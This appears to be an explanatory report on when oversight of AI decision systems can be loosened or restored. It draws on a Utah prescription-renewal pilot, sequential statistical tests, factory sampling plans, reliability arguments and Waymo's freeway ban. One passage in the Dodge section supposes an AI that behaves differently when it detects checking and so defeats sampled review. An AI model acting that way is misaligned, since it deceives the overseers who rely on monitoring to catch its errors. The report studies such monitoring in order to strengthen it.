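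Comparing the AI with existing practice is fair, and most patients probably do not get the full reassessment at every refill that critics hold up as the ideal. The memorandum also argues that the pilot's drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, but its own examples weaken that claim. It names metformin and statins as drugs for which recent laboratory results are relevant, and both are on Doctronic's list.

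The state also proposed extra checks for particular drugs:

- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.
- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. They would also see a physician at about 90 days.
- Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at 60 days and every three months after that.
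- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

By October, Doctronic's list no longer included the heart drug flecainide or the headache drug butalbital. Removing them addresses known risks more directly than reviewing more cases would, because a physician can decide without seeing 250 renewals that software shouldn't renew flecainide on its own.

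Responsibility for harm was also disputed. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The memorandum proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The state now bars participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

The state also argues that delay is harmful, citing an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking medicines as prescribed. This is relevant to the risk of holding back a good system. But patients in the first phase can already get renewals through Doctronic, so keeping full review mainly takes physician time and slows renewals somewhat. Any deaths caused by extra months of review would likely be a tiny fraction of that figure.

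Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticized the state early on for having no plan for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The state has since started an evaluation, which includes outside validation of the data Doctronic reports, and has set up a working group with the medical board. If the evaluators see only the AI's summaries, however, they will miss what the summaries leave out, as Doctronic's own reviewers do.

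Doctronic was still in the first phase in August 2026, although The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's initial term ran to October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state.

### Utah's newer rules

Utah has continued to approve pilots. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, Vaidya (2026) reported three more in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

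The state's published rule for pilots that start new treatments is more demanding in some ways than either renewal agreement. In one such pilot, Nolla Health uses AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To apply for retrospective review, the company needs at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, and no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". Later, physicians would review at least 10% of cases a month.

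Using two physicians lets the state measure how often they agree with each other, and so judge whether 95% is a sensible target.

A separate condition for hard stops is also sensible, because many easy agreements do not make up for one dangerous miss. But its value depends on how many cases involve a hard stop. Suppose 300 cases include 15 patients whom the AI should have refused to treat, for example because they were pregnant. Even if it caught all 15, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 18%. The state would learn more if it set a minimum number of hard-stop cases, and it could use simulated patients to reach that number without putting anyone at risk.

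## Rules that tighten and loosen review as results arrive

Utah's gates are assessed after a fixed number of cases. An organisation that receives new verdicts every week will want to act sooner, lightening review when results are good and restoring it when they turn bad. Ordinary confidence bounds don't support these repeated decisions, because they are valid only when results are checked once, at a sample size chosen beforehand.

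### Looking every week

Suppose the expense company will lighten review as soon as it is 95% confident that fewer than 4% of claims are wrong. Reviewers read 200 random claims a week, and a manager looks at each week's results separately. Three errors in 200 give an upper bound of 3.8% on the error rate, so the manager relaxes review the first week reviewers find three or fewer.

If the true error rate is 4%, the system has about a 4% chance of passing in any one week, which is within the 5% the company accepted. But a system that fails one week can still pass the next.

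| Weekly looks | Chance that a system with a 4% error rate has passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 26 | 65% |
| 52 | 88% |

The company could divide the 5% risk among ten planned looks, allowing 0.5% for each. It would then relax review only after a week with at most one error, and the bad system would have less than a 3% chance of passing in ten weeks. But a good system with a 2% error rate would pass only 61% of the time, because each look uses only that week's evidence. Under the fixed rule that allows 28 errors in 1,000 claims, the same system passes 97% of the time with half as much reading.

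Pooling all the weeks into one growing sample uses the evidence better, but testing that sample repeatedly still raises the risk of false positives. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated this problem for Netflix, where they had seen developers rerun ordinary tests in the hope of spotting faults early. They generated two streams of random numbers from the same distribution and tested for a difference after every new pair, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests gave false positives in 64 and 57 of 100 runs, while a test designed for repeated use gave none.

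### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test for results that arrive one at a time, the sequential probability ratio test. The company picks an error rate it would be happy with, say 1%, and one it would not accept, say 3%. After each checked claim, it calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at 3% than at 1%:

**Ratio = (0.03 ÷ 0.01)^errors × (0.97 ÷ 0.99)^correct outputs**

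An error triples the ratio, and a correct output lowers it by about 2%. If the company accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, it fails the system when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05) and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19. The company keeps checking outputs while the ratio is between those limits.

With no errors, the ratio falls below 1/19 after 145 outputs. Each error triples the ratio, which takes about 54 more correct outputs to cancel.

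| Errors so far | Correct outputs needed to pass | The system fails if this error arrives within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 199 | – |
| 2 | 252 | – |
| 3 | 306 | the first 17 correct outputs |
| 4 | 360 | the first 71 |
| 5 | 414 | the first 124 |

On average, the test needs roughly 300 checks to reach a decision on a system with a 1% error rate and 230 for one with a 3% rate. A test that has the same risks of a wrong decision but evaluates the results only once, at the end, needs about 520 checks and allows at most nine errors.

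Wald's test gives no guarantee when the true error rate lies between the two rates the company picked. With an error rate of 2%, the expense system would pass about two times in five, after an average of about 400 checks. A company that considers 2% unacceptable should therefore use 2% as the higher of the two rates, though the test will then take longer.

The test also takes a long time to rule out rare errors. To distinguish a serious error rate of 0.03% from one of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read at least 4,200 claims without finding a serious error, which would take 21 weeks at 200 claims a week.

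A system can also pass quickly because reviewers checked too narrow a set of cases. A system with a 1% error rate has a 23% chance of getting its first 145 claims right. At 200 checks a week, it would then pass before the first week ended, without being checked on any claims from the end of the quarter or the annual conference. The company could reasonably require a minimum number of weeks as well as a passing ratio.

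The idea is well established in industry. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for sequential sampling plans (ISO, 2005) includes records and administrative procedures in its scope, as well as manufactured goods.

### Bounds that hold at every look

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but the company will want to keep monitoring the system afterwards. One approach, called testing by betting, starts from the reciprocal of the ratio in Wald's test.

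The company can test whether the error rate is 3% or more by starting with an imaginary £1 and betting on each output that the rate is lower. Every correct output multiplies the money by 0.99 ÷ 0.97, a gain of about 2%, and every error cuts it to a third. On average, the bets break even if the error rate is 3% and lose money if it is higher. In either case, the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting goes on. The company can therefore check the total after every claim and, if it ever reaches £20, reject an error rate of 3% or more at 95% confidence.

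This freedom costs some extra checks. The next table compares the number needed to show that the error rate is below 3%.

| Errors found | One planned look | A look after every claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 147 |
| 1 | 157 | 202 |
| 2 | 208 | 257 |

The company has to fix the size of the bets in advance. The bets here suit a system with a 1% error rate and are less efficient for one with a 2% rate.

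A confidence sequence applies this reasoning to every possible error rate. A different person bets against each rate, and the rates whose bettors have not yet reached £20 form an interval, which changes with each new verdict. If the true rate stays the same, there is at least a 95% probability that every interval in the sequence contains it.

Confidence sequences that make few assumptions can require much more data. The formulas that Lindon and colleagues use put a band around the whole distribution of a measurement, such as a loading time. With 1,000 observations, the band extends 4.3 percentage points either side if the results are checked once, and 8.7 points if they can be checked any number of times. Narrowing the wider band to 4.3 points would take about four times as much data.

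### How Netflix uses such tests

Like Google, Netflix tries new versions of its software on a small share of users first. Lindon and colleagues describe two faults that a sequential test caught. One version made programmes slower to start, which the test detected after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the median delay was estimated to have risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. Another version stopped some devices from playing programmes at all, which the test detected in about 11 seconds. The older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

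A test that stops only when it finds a fault could run forever on a good release. Lindon and colleagues therefore added a second stopping rule. The developer states the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and the test stops and the release passes once the confidence sequence rules out any larger difference. A company that wants to reduce review needs this second kind of rule, because the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that the error rate is low.

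Tests on expense claims would be slower because the expense company gets only 200 human verdicts a week, whereas Netflix's servers automatically record every start and failure. A false alarm at Netflix delays a good release, but a false pass at the expense company removes checks from a bad system. The company might therefore allow a 1% risk of relaxing review wrongly and a 10% risk of tightening it wrongly.

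Using information that is already available can shorten the wait for a result. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that adjusting for users' pre-test behaviour shortened such release tests. For expense claims, the equivalent would be facts known before anyone reads a claim, such as its size or currency.

### Monitoring with few human verdicts

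Recent research applies always-valid bounds to machine learning models already in use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains the basic scheme, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced. The operator measures the model's error rate before release and chooses how much deterioration to tolerate. After release, the operator calculates an always-valid lower bound on the error rate, and an alarm sounds when this bound rises above the original rate plus the tolerance. If the expense system began at 2% and the company tolerated one extra percentage point, the alarm would sound only when the lower bound rose above 3%.

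*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) builds its alarm from betting tests and makes no assumption about how the incoming cases will change. The method suits a company that can't predict what claims its staff will submit next year.

But someone has to supply the true answers. According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), methods that use no human labels can guarantee a limit on false alarms only by making assumptions about the model's confidence scores. The paper instead combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones, using the prediction-powered correction described earlier for automated judges. It reports faster and more accurate monitoring than using either kind of label alone.

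A change in the cases isn't necessarily harmful. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), which covers monitoring with a limited labeling budget, counts changes in the inputs as safe if the risk stays below a set limit. An expense company that opened an office in Japan would receive many unfamiliar receipts, and an alarm that responded only to novelty would go off even if the system read them perfectly.

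An average over the system's whole history reacts slowly. If the expense system runs at a 2% error rate for 50 weeks and then at 4% for ten, the average over all 60 weeks is only 2.3%. A newly started betting test reacts much faster. Suppose each error doubles the money and each correct claim costs about 2% of it, which makes the bets fair at a 2% error rate. After a jump to 4%, the money would reach £20 in about 400 checks, or two weeks. But if the same test had already run through ten good weeks, the money would have shrunk so much that recovering it would take about ten more weeks. The company should therefore restart its alarm regularly, even though each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

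### Dodge's plan for a production line

Factories faced a similar problem long before AI. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge proposed a plan for goods that leave a production line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its two steps:

1. Inspectors check every item until they have found i good ones in a row.
2. They then check only a fraction f, chosen without bias. At the first faulty item, they go back to checking everything.

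If each output is wrong with probability p, the long-run review rate is:

**Review rate = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)**

Suppose the expense company sets i at 100 and f at 10%. With a 2% error rate, each spell of full checking averages 327 claims, because an error usually interrupts the run before it reaches 100. Each spell of sampling averages 500 claims, of which reviewers read 50. They therefore read 377 of every 827 claims, or about 46%.

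The next table assumes that reviewers notice every error they read and correct it before it takes effect.

| Error rate | Long-run review rate | Errors a week in 2,000 claims | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 10 | 8 |
| 1% | 23% | 20 | 15 |
| 2% | 46% | 40 | 22 |
| 4% | 87% | 80 | 11 |

The rule reduces review for a good system and restores it for a bad one without anyone having to estimate the error rate. As the system gets worse, more errors take effect at first, then fewer, because reviewers end up checking almost everything. With these settings, errors that take effect average at most about 1.1% of claims, whatever the system's error rate, as long as that rate is stable. A fixed 10% check would let 72 errors a week through at a 4% error rate. In simulations, Mayureesawan found that the long-run formulas are very good approximations from about 2,000 items, which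 is one week of expense claims.

Hryniewicz thinks the plan's weakest point is its return to full checking after a single error, because this makes the workload change so often. The expense company would switch between sampling and full checking about five times a week. Its reviewers would need 20 hours a week when sampling claims and 200 when checking all of them, and no manager can staff a team that way. Each time full checking resumed, the company would have to let claims queue or cap the system's volume.

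Later versions allow more errors before full checking resumes. In one that Dodge published with Torrey in 1951, inspectors who find an error during sampling return to full checking only if they find another within the next k sampled items. If k is also 100, the expense company's review rate falls from 46% to 31%, and the errors that take effect rise from 22 a week to about 28. Another version, which would be easier to staff, raises the sampling rate after a certain number of errors and restores full checking after a larger number.

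### Switching rules for batches

ISO 2859-1 is a widely used standard for inspecting goods in batches. The buyer and supplier agree on an acceptance quality limit, a percentage of faulty items that the supplier should not exceed on average. An inspector checks a random sample from each batch, and the batch passes if the sample has no more than a set number of faults. The standard's switching rules then make later inspection lighter or stricter depending on these results.

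IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a software manual, gives the thresholds from the 1999 edition:

| Change in inspection | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened to discontinued | Five batches fail while tightened inspection applies |
| Normal to reduced | The switching score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority approves |
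| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, production becomes irregular or other conditions warrant it |

"Discontinued" means the buyer stops accepting batches based on samples until quality improves. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to withdraw it or check every decision.

A batch that barely passes doesn't count toward lighter inspection. In the manual's example, the inspector checks 125 items, and the batch passes if they contain no more than two faults. The batch adds three points to the switching score only if it has at most one fault, which is the next stricter limit. Otherwise the score returns to zero. Lighter inspection requires 30 points, so it begins only after ten such batches in a row, and it ends after one bad batch.

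If each week's expense claims formed a batch and the company used the example's limits, the 2% system would fail in 46% of weeks and soon move to tightened inspection. Its chance of ten good weeks in a row would be about one in 300,000. A system with a 0.2% error rate would have about a 77% chance of good results in all of its first ten weeks. The rule is very hard to pass by luck, partly because it requires repeated good results rather than just one. Someone must also approve a move to lighter inspection, while failures trigger stricter inspection without approval.

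Skip-lot sampling goes further by leaving some batches unchecked. Perry (1990), in *Skip-Lot Sampling*, traces it to a plan that Dodge introduced in 1955. Under the 2005 skip-lot standard, as IFS describes it, a supplier qualifies after having at least ten batches in a row accepted and earning 50 points within the last 20 batches. Where two faults are allowed, the supplier earns five points for a sample with no faults and three for a sample with one, while two or more faults reset the score. After a bad result, the supplier must requalify within six batches, or inspectors return to checking every batch.

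ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the standard's third edition, adds skip-lot sampling to the main switching rules. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, notes that "supplier" in the revised rules includes a team that passes work to another part of the same organisation. The expense company's AI team would therefore count as a supplier.

Skipping batches is still a poor choice for the company. If reviewers ignored every second week, they could completely miss a fault that lasted a week. Reading 63 claims a week takes about as much work as reading 125 every other week, and it leaves no week unreviewed.

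Inspectors also need to know what to do with a batch that fails. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter that covers billing records as well as machine parts, suggests checking every item in the failed batch and redoing the faulty ones. In one example that fits the expense company, inspectors check 50 items from a batch of 2,000 and allow at most two errors. With a 2% error rate, about one week in 13 would fail, and reviewers would read an average of 203 claims a week. A fixed 10% check would require almost the same amount of reading, and about 36 errors a week would take effect under either rule. But if the error rate rose to 6%, most weeks would fail and reviewers would read nearly 1,200 claims a week on average. To use this plan, the company would have to hold each week's payments until reviewers finished the sample.

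### Whether the factory rules suit AI outputs

Of the AI schemes described so far, Recidiviz's comes closest to these rules, because a sustained spike in errors sends its tool back a phase. Recidiviz doesn't publish how many errors count as a spike, so outsiders can't calculate how its rule would behave. ISO's standard covers records and administrative procedures, so the method evidently wasn't intended only for physical goods. But the calculations above depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI outputs.

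Dodge's formula assumes that inspectors recognise every fault. If the expense company's reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the 2% system looks like one with a 1.4% error rate, so the long-run review rate falls from 46% to 31%, and 31 errors a week take effect instead of 22. Factory inspectors also miss faults, and the 2026 edition of ISO's standard has a clause on inspection errors. If the company measures its reviewers' catch rate with planted errors, it can adjust the rule. With a 70% catch rate, raising i from 100 to 143 brings the review rate back to 46%, although more errors still take effect than with perfect reviewers.

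The formula also assumes that the process is "in control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines this as a constant probability of a fault, with each item's faults independent of every other's. Software violates the second condition when it misreads a rule and so gets every claim under that rule wrong. A run of 100 correct claims may include none to which that rule applies. ISO applies its rules separately to goods from different production processes, and the company could do the same for hotel bills, mileage and foreign invoices. However, categories with fewer claims would take longer to qualify for lighter review.

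When errors share a cause, finding one can also help reviewers find the others. Hryniewicz describes a plan by Derman and colleagues in which an inspector who finds a faulty item checks the whole segment of production it came from. The expense company could choose a more useful segment, such as every past claim in the currency that the system misread, whereas a factory may be unable to trace parts that share a hidden flaw.

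A changing error rate is a greater threat to the guarantee. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that Dodge's plan still limits the share of faults that get through when the error rate changes, but the limit is higher. With the expense company's settings, it rises from 1.1% to 8.2%. The worst case is a system that makes no errors while reviewers check every claim and only errors while they check a sample. Each cycle then has 100 correct claims followed by an average of ten wrong ones, of which reviewers catch one and nine take effect. Nine in 110 is 8.2%.

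Hryniewicz repeats a description of this worst case as the work of an "evil demon" trying to outwit the inspector, and calls such conditions hardly realistic. They are a little more realistic for expense claims, since a dishonest employee might wait for light checking before submitting a forged invoice. An AI system that behaved differently when it could tell that people were checking would also be closer to the worst case than any machine tool is. The company can reduce both risks by choosing which claims to check at random and not revealing to staff or the software whether full checking is in force.

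A sudden jump in the error rate is more likely than a demon, and Dodge's plan handles it well. At a 10% review rate, an average of nine errors take effect before a reviewer reads one, however high the new error rate is. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they read, an average of about 13 take effect before one is caught. If the system suddenly got every tenth claim wrong, full checking would resume after about 140 claims, on the day of the jump. The plan gives no such protection against a change that affects only a kind of claim the company seldom receives. A planned software update is a reason to resume full checking without waiting for an error.

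Dodge's plan also treats all errors the same. Either a lunch allowance that is £3 too low or a forged invoice sends the company back to full checking. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) divides faults into classes by seriousness and sets a much lower limit for the worst. The company could likewise keep one count of all errors and another of serious ones.

If 0.1% of claims contain a serious error, runs of 100 claims without one are so common that the rule would hardly ever leave the 10% rate. If the company instead required 3,000 such claims in a row, each spell of full checking would last nearly ten weeks on average, and the long-run review rate would be 69%. The company would probably do better to keep a permanent gate on the kinds of claim that can go seriously wrong, such as large invoices from new suppliers, and use Dodge's rule for the rest.

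## When past results stop being a guide

A company that checks fewer claims because past checks went well assumes that future claims will be like past ones. The RAND calculation of how far driverless cars must drive without a death depends on the same assumption. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes that the inference assumes the system and its use stay the same. Even when they do, a clean record is weaker evidence than one might expect.

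### What a clean record supports

Suppose reviewers have read 3,000 random expense claims and found no serious error. The company wants to know the chance that the next m claims will also contain none. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which states how likely each possible error rate seemed before anyone checked, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean cases, it gives:

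**Chance that the next m cases are clean = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)**

When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the equivalent result for running time, that software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The expense company took 15 weeks to complete its 3,000 checks, which give an even chance that the next 3,000 claims will be free of serious errors. The system processes that many claims in a week and a half. For a 95% chance of no serious errors, the limit is about the next 158 claims.

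Littlewood and Strigini call this prior, which treats every error rate as equally likely, "rather unrealistic". Nobody would release a system that they thought as likely to be wrong 90% of the time as 1%. But a prior spread evenly between 0% and 5% gives practically the same result, because 3,000 clean checks have already ruled out high error rates. Only a strong belief that the rate is close to zero helps much. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer concludes after 1,000 clean hours that the software has an even chance of surviving another million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test began.

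### Confidence from before the release

Strigini and several colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend, and the calculation sets the rest to whatever makes the prediction worst. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this method to systems released in stages. In the simplest version, the assessor supplies only the probability that the system has no dangerous fault.

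Suppose the expense company was 82% sure before release that its system could never make a serious error. After 3,000 clean checks, the calculation runs as follows:

1. If there is a fault, a frequent one would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one would do little harm in the next 3,000 claims. The worst case lies in between, at about one serious error in 4,000 claims.
2. A fault of that frequency has a 47.5% chance of staying hidden for 3,000 claims. The probability that there is no fault therefore rises from 82% to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475), or 90.6%.
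3. The chance that the next 3,000 claims are clean is 90.6% plus 47.5% of the remaining 9.4%, which comes to 95%.

The prior has raised the chance from 50% to 95%. Figures from Bishop and colleagues show that predicting further ahead requires a stronger prior.

| Further operation, compared with the clean record so far | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| A fifth as much | 50% |
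| Half as much | 72% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| Three times as much | 90% |
| Ten times as much | 93% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

In the last row, the assessor has to be almost as sure before seeing the record as after, so the record adds almost no confidence.

Assurance from a clean record lasts for less time when the workload is growing. With 92% prior confidence, the record supports about five times as much further operation as it covers. If the number of vehicles in use grows linearly from zero, that further operation takes only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the record did. An expense company that started with no claims and handled a fixed number more each month than the month before would get about 17 months of assurance from a clean year, compared with five years at a constant workload.

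Few AI decision systems could justify such a prior. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible for very simple functions, such as a monitor that brakes for a fixed obstacle, but not generally for a car's main controls, which rely on machine learning. John Rushby of SRI, a research institute, argues that the established ways of gaining confidence in software before use do not work for deep learning, which leaves developers with little to rely on except the system's record. The expense company might be nearly certain about a short rule that blocks large payments to new suppliers, but it could not justify being 82% sure that a language model will never make a serious error.

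The calculation also no longer applies after a single serious error, because the error proves that a fault exists, and the expense system makes two a week. The assessor could instead start out confident that the error rate is below some small figure, but Bishop and colleagues point out that no number of clean cases would then support a lower figure. If the figure were one in 1,000, the predicted error rate would be no lower than that even after a billion clean cases.

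*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the summary of a talk on autonomous vehicles, rejects the approach more broadly. It argues that relying on early mishap-free testing, or on a belief that the system is "probably perfect", exposes road users to undue risk, and that phased release of updates does too. It proposes building instead on the safety case, a reasoned argument that the design is safe. The objection is strong where a failure could kill someone who never agreed to take part, but weaker for expense claims, where the company can cap most losses and repair many of them.

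Both face a problem that Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) raise in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*: some failures are neither random nor independent, and safety often depends on unusual cases. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) acknowledge in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that prior assessments can also be badly wrong, citing the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

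### A new version of the system

Past checks can stop being a reliable guide to future decisions when the software is updated, the cases change, the people around the system behave differently, or the system is given wider authority. A company knows about its own software updates, but a supplier may alter the underlying model without announcing it. The company can detect such a change by rerunning a fixed set of old claims every night and investigating if more answers change than usual.

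An update can do any amount of damage. Littlewood and Strigini call the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded", and see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much an old record still counts after the system or its setting changes. In its example, the developer of a driverless car is 90% sure, before road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. With that prior, 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's figure of 275 million miles. The developer then releases a new version or sends the same version to a new city.

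| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the developer is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. This is because the developer's strong prior belief was about the old version. For the new one, the developer claims only that it is probably no worse, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining 20%, in which the old version is almost perfect and the new one only just misses the standard. A developer with equally good evidence about the new design would do better to assess it afresh.

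Because even 1% of doubt matters, the two versions are worth comparing directly. The expense company could run both on the same 3,000 claims. If they disagree on 3% of them, reviewers have 90 claims to read, which takes nine hours. Where the versions agree, the new one can only repeat the old one's mistakes. If reviewers find no new serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is about 0.1%.

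If the old version's upper bound was 0.1%, the new version's rate is below 0.2% with at least 90% confidence. Supporting the same claim from scratch would take about 1,150 clean checks, or 115 hours. The saving shrinks if the versions disagree often. The company should run the old version twice to find out how many disagreements are due to random variation.

### Different cases

The expense company can detect a change in its cases by comparing the current mix of currencies, amounts and categories with the mix during the original checks. If only the proportions have changed, it can often recalculate the error rate instead of rechecking claims. If the foreign office with the 10% error rate grew from 5% of claims to 20%, and the rate for all other claims stayed at 1.6%, weekly errors would rise from 40 to about 65.

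The company has no error rate for a new kind of claim, so reviewers should check every such claim until they have the 99 clean checks needed to put the upper bound on its error rate below 3%.

Old results may still be useful evidence if the new cases resemble the old ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and must now drive in summer. The assessor in their example is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 clean winter traffic scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less evidence.

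Recalculating requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The expense company should therefore record the software version, claim type and error type for each checked claim.

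### Different behaviour and wider authority

People adapt to a system, and this may not show in the software or the mix of claims. In the earlier example, where taxi fares below £20 go unquestioned, claims between £18 and £20 might rise from 40 a week to 90. Reading all 90 would take nine hours, but a false claim may come with a plausible receipt, so reviewers would have to contact some of the taxi firms.

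Managers may also stop looking at their staff's claims because they think the system will catch any problem, and more bad claims will then reach it. Checks from before such a change were made under different conditions, so the company should estimate its current error rate from recent checks only. It should also keep some random checks permanently, because they may be the only way it notices the change.

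Somebody has to grant a system wider authority, so the change should be easy to detect, but small steps can escape attention. Rushby describes how this happened with MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX feature that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first designed it to act only when both the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-forces passed a limit. It later extended MCAS to less extreme manoeuvres and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor could trigger it in routine flight. Faulty sensors appear to have done so before the Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes. In Rushby's view, the software behaved as its requirements specified, so a clean record of meeting those requirements would have given no protection.

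When a company widens a system's authority, the error rate may stay the same while the consequences get worse. A wrong refusal wastes a reviewer's time when it is only a draft, but it may cost an employee hundreds of pounds once it takes effect. The company can begin by spending a few hours checking which of the errors it has already found would be serious under the new arrangement. It should then have a person review every decision that uses the new power before it takes effect, since its earlier checks covered none of these decisions.

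### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for deciding in advance what the maker of an AI medical device must show about a new version. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker submits a plan for future changes when it applies to sell the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the maker can later make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, though some modifications still require one. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

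The main benefit is that the company chooses the tests before seeing the results. A company that has already paid for an update will be tempted to settle for whatever test the update passes.

The expense company could write a similar plan. If it changed how the system reads receipts, the plan might require it to compare the old and new versions on 3,000 claims and find no new serious errors. If it switched to another supplier's model, the system might have to go back to handling claims from a single office, with human approval of every claim. A higher payment limit would fall outside the plan and need a separate decision. The plan would cover only changes the company makes, so it would not protect against changes in the claims or claimants.

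### What a reversal rule needs

A reversal rule is a condition, set in advance, under which an organisation tightens review again or withdraws the system. One example is an automatic return to full checking after an error. To carry out the rule, the organisation needs a clear trigger, someone responsible for it, people who can take the work back, and a way to correct decisions already made.

The measured error rate changes too slowly to be the only trigger, because serious errors appear so rarely in a weekly sample that the company might wait months to see a change. Finding that the system paid one forged invoice should be enough to stop similar payments the same day.

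The owner should be able to stop the system without anyone else's agreement, and should not be the manager whose cost savings depend on it. Suppose a fault adds 20 wrong decisions a week. If the company takes four weeks to notice the fault and two more to agree on what to do, 120 extra wrong decisions take effect, 40 of them after the company knew about the problem.

Many companies will find it hardest to take work back from the system. If the expense company has kept only 20 hours of reviewer time, 1,800 claims a week will join a queue. It should plan to take back particular kinds of claim, starting with the riskiest, and know where it would find more staff. Reviewers can stay in practice by deciding a small sample of claims without seeing the system's answer.

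The Australian government's rollout criteria deal mainly with the software. Agencies should be able to return automatically to the last stable version after a predefined type of critical failure. A person has to analyse any other failure and decide what to do. This division is sensible, but restoring an older version helps only if the update caused the fault. If the cause is a new type of invoice, or employees who have learned which fares go unquestioned, the older version will probably make the same mistakes.

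Restoring old software does not help an employee whose claim the system has already refused. The company has to find every claim the fault could have affected, decide those claims again, and pay what it owes without waiting for complaints. It can do this only if it has kept the original claims and a record of which software version decided each one.

### Waymo's freeway rides

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but left the rest of the company's authority in place. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. A separate incident in San Francisco involved highway patrol vehicles. After the order, Waymo voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets and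 continued its service on ordinary streets.

Waymo had recorded 271 million driverless miles by June, but that record could not show whether its cars were safe near freeway construction. Closures must make up a tiny share of those miles, so the cars could often make mistakes at them and still have a low overall crash rate. To show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than 1% of closures, Waymo would need about 300 encounters without such a mistake, however many ordinary miles the cars also drove. The encounters would have to be at different places, since cars that meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake.

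The DMV acted partly because the incursions continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps that followed similar incidents on May 18. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as the second time in 2026 that Waymo had to halt freeway rides in the state. The continued incursions support Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a plausible repair is not yet evidence that the fault has gone.

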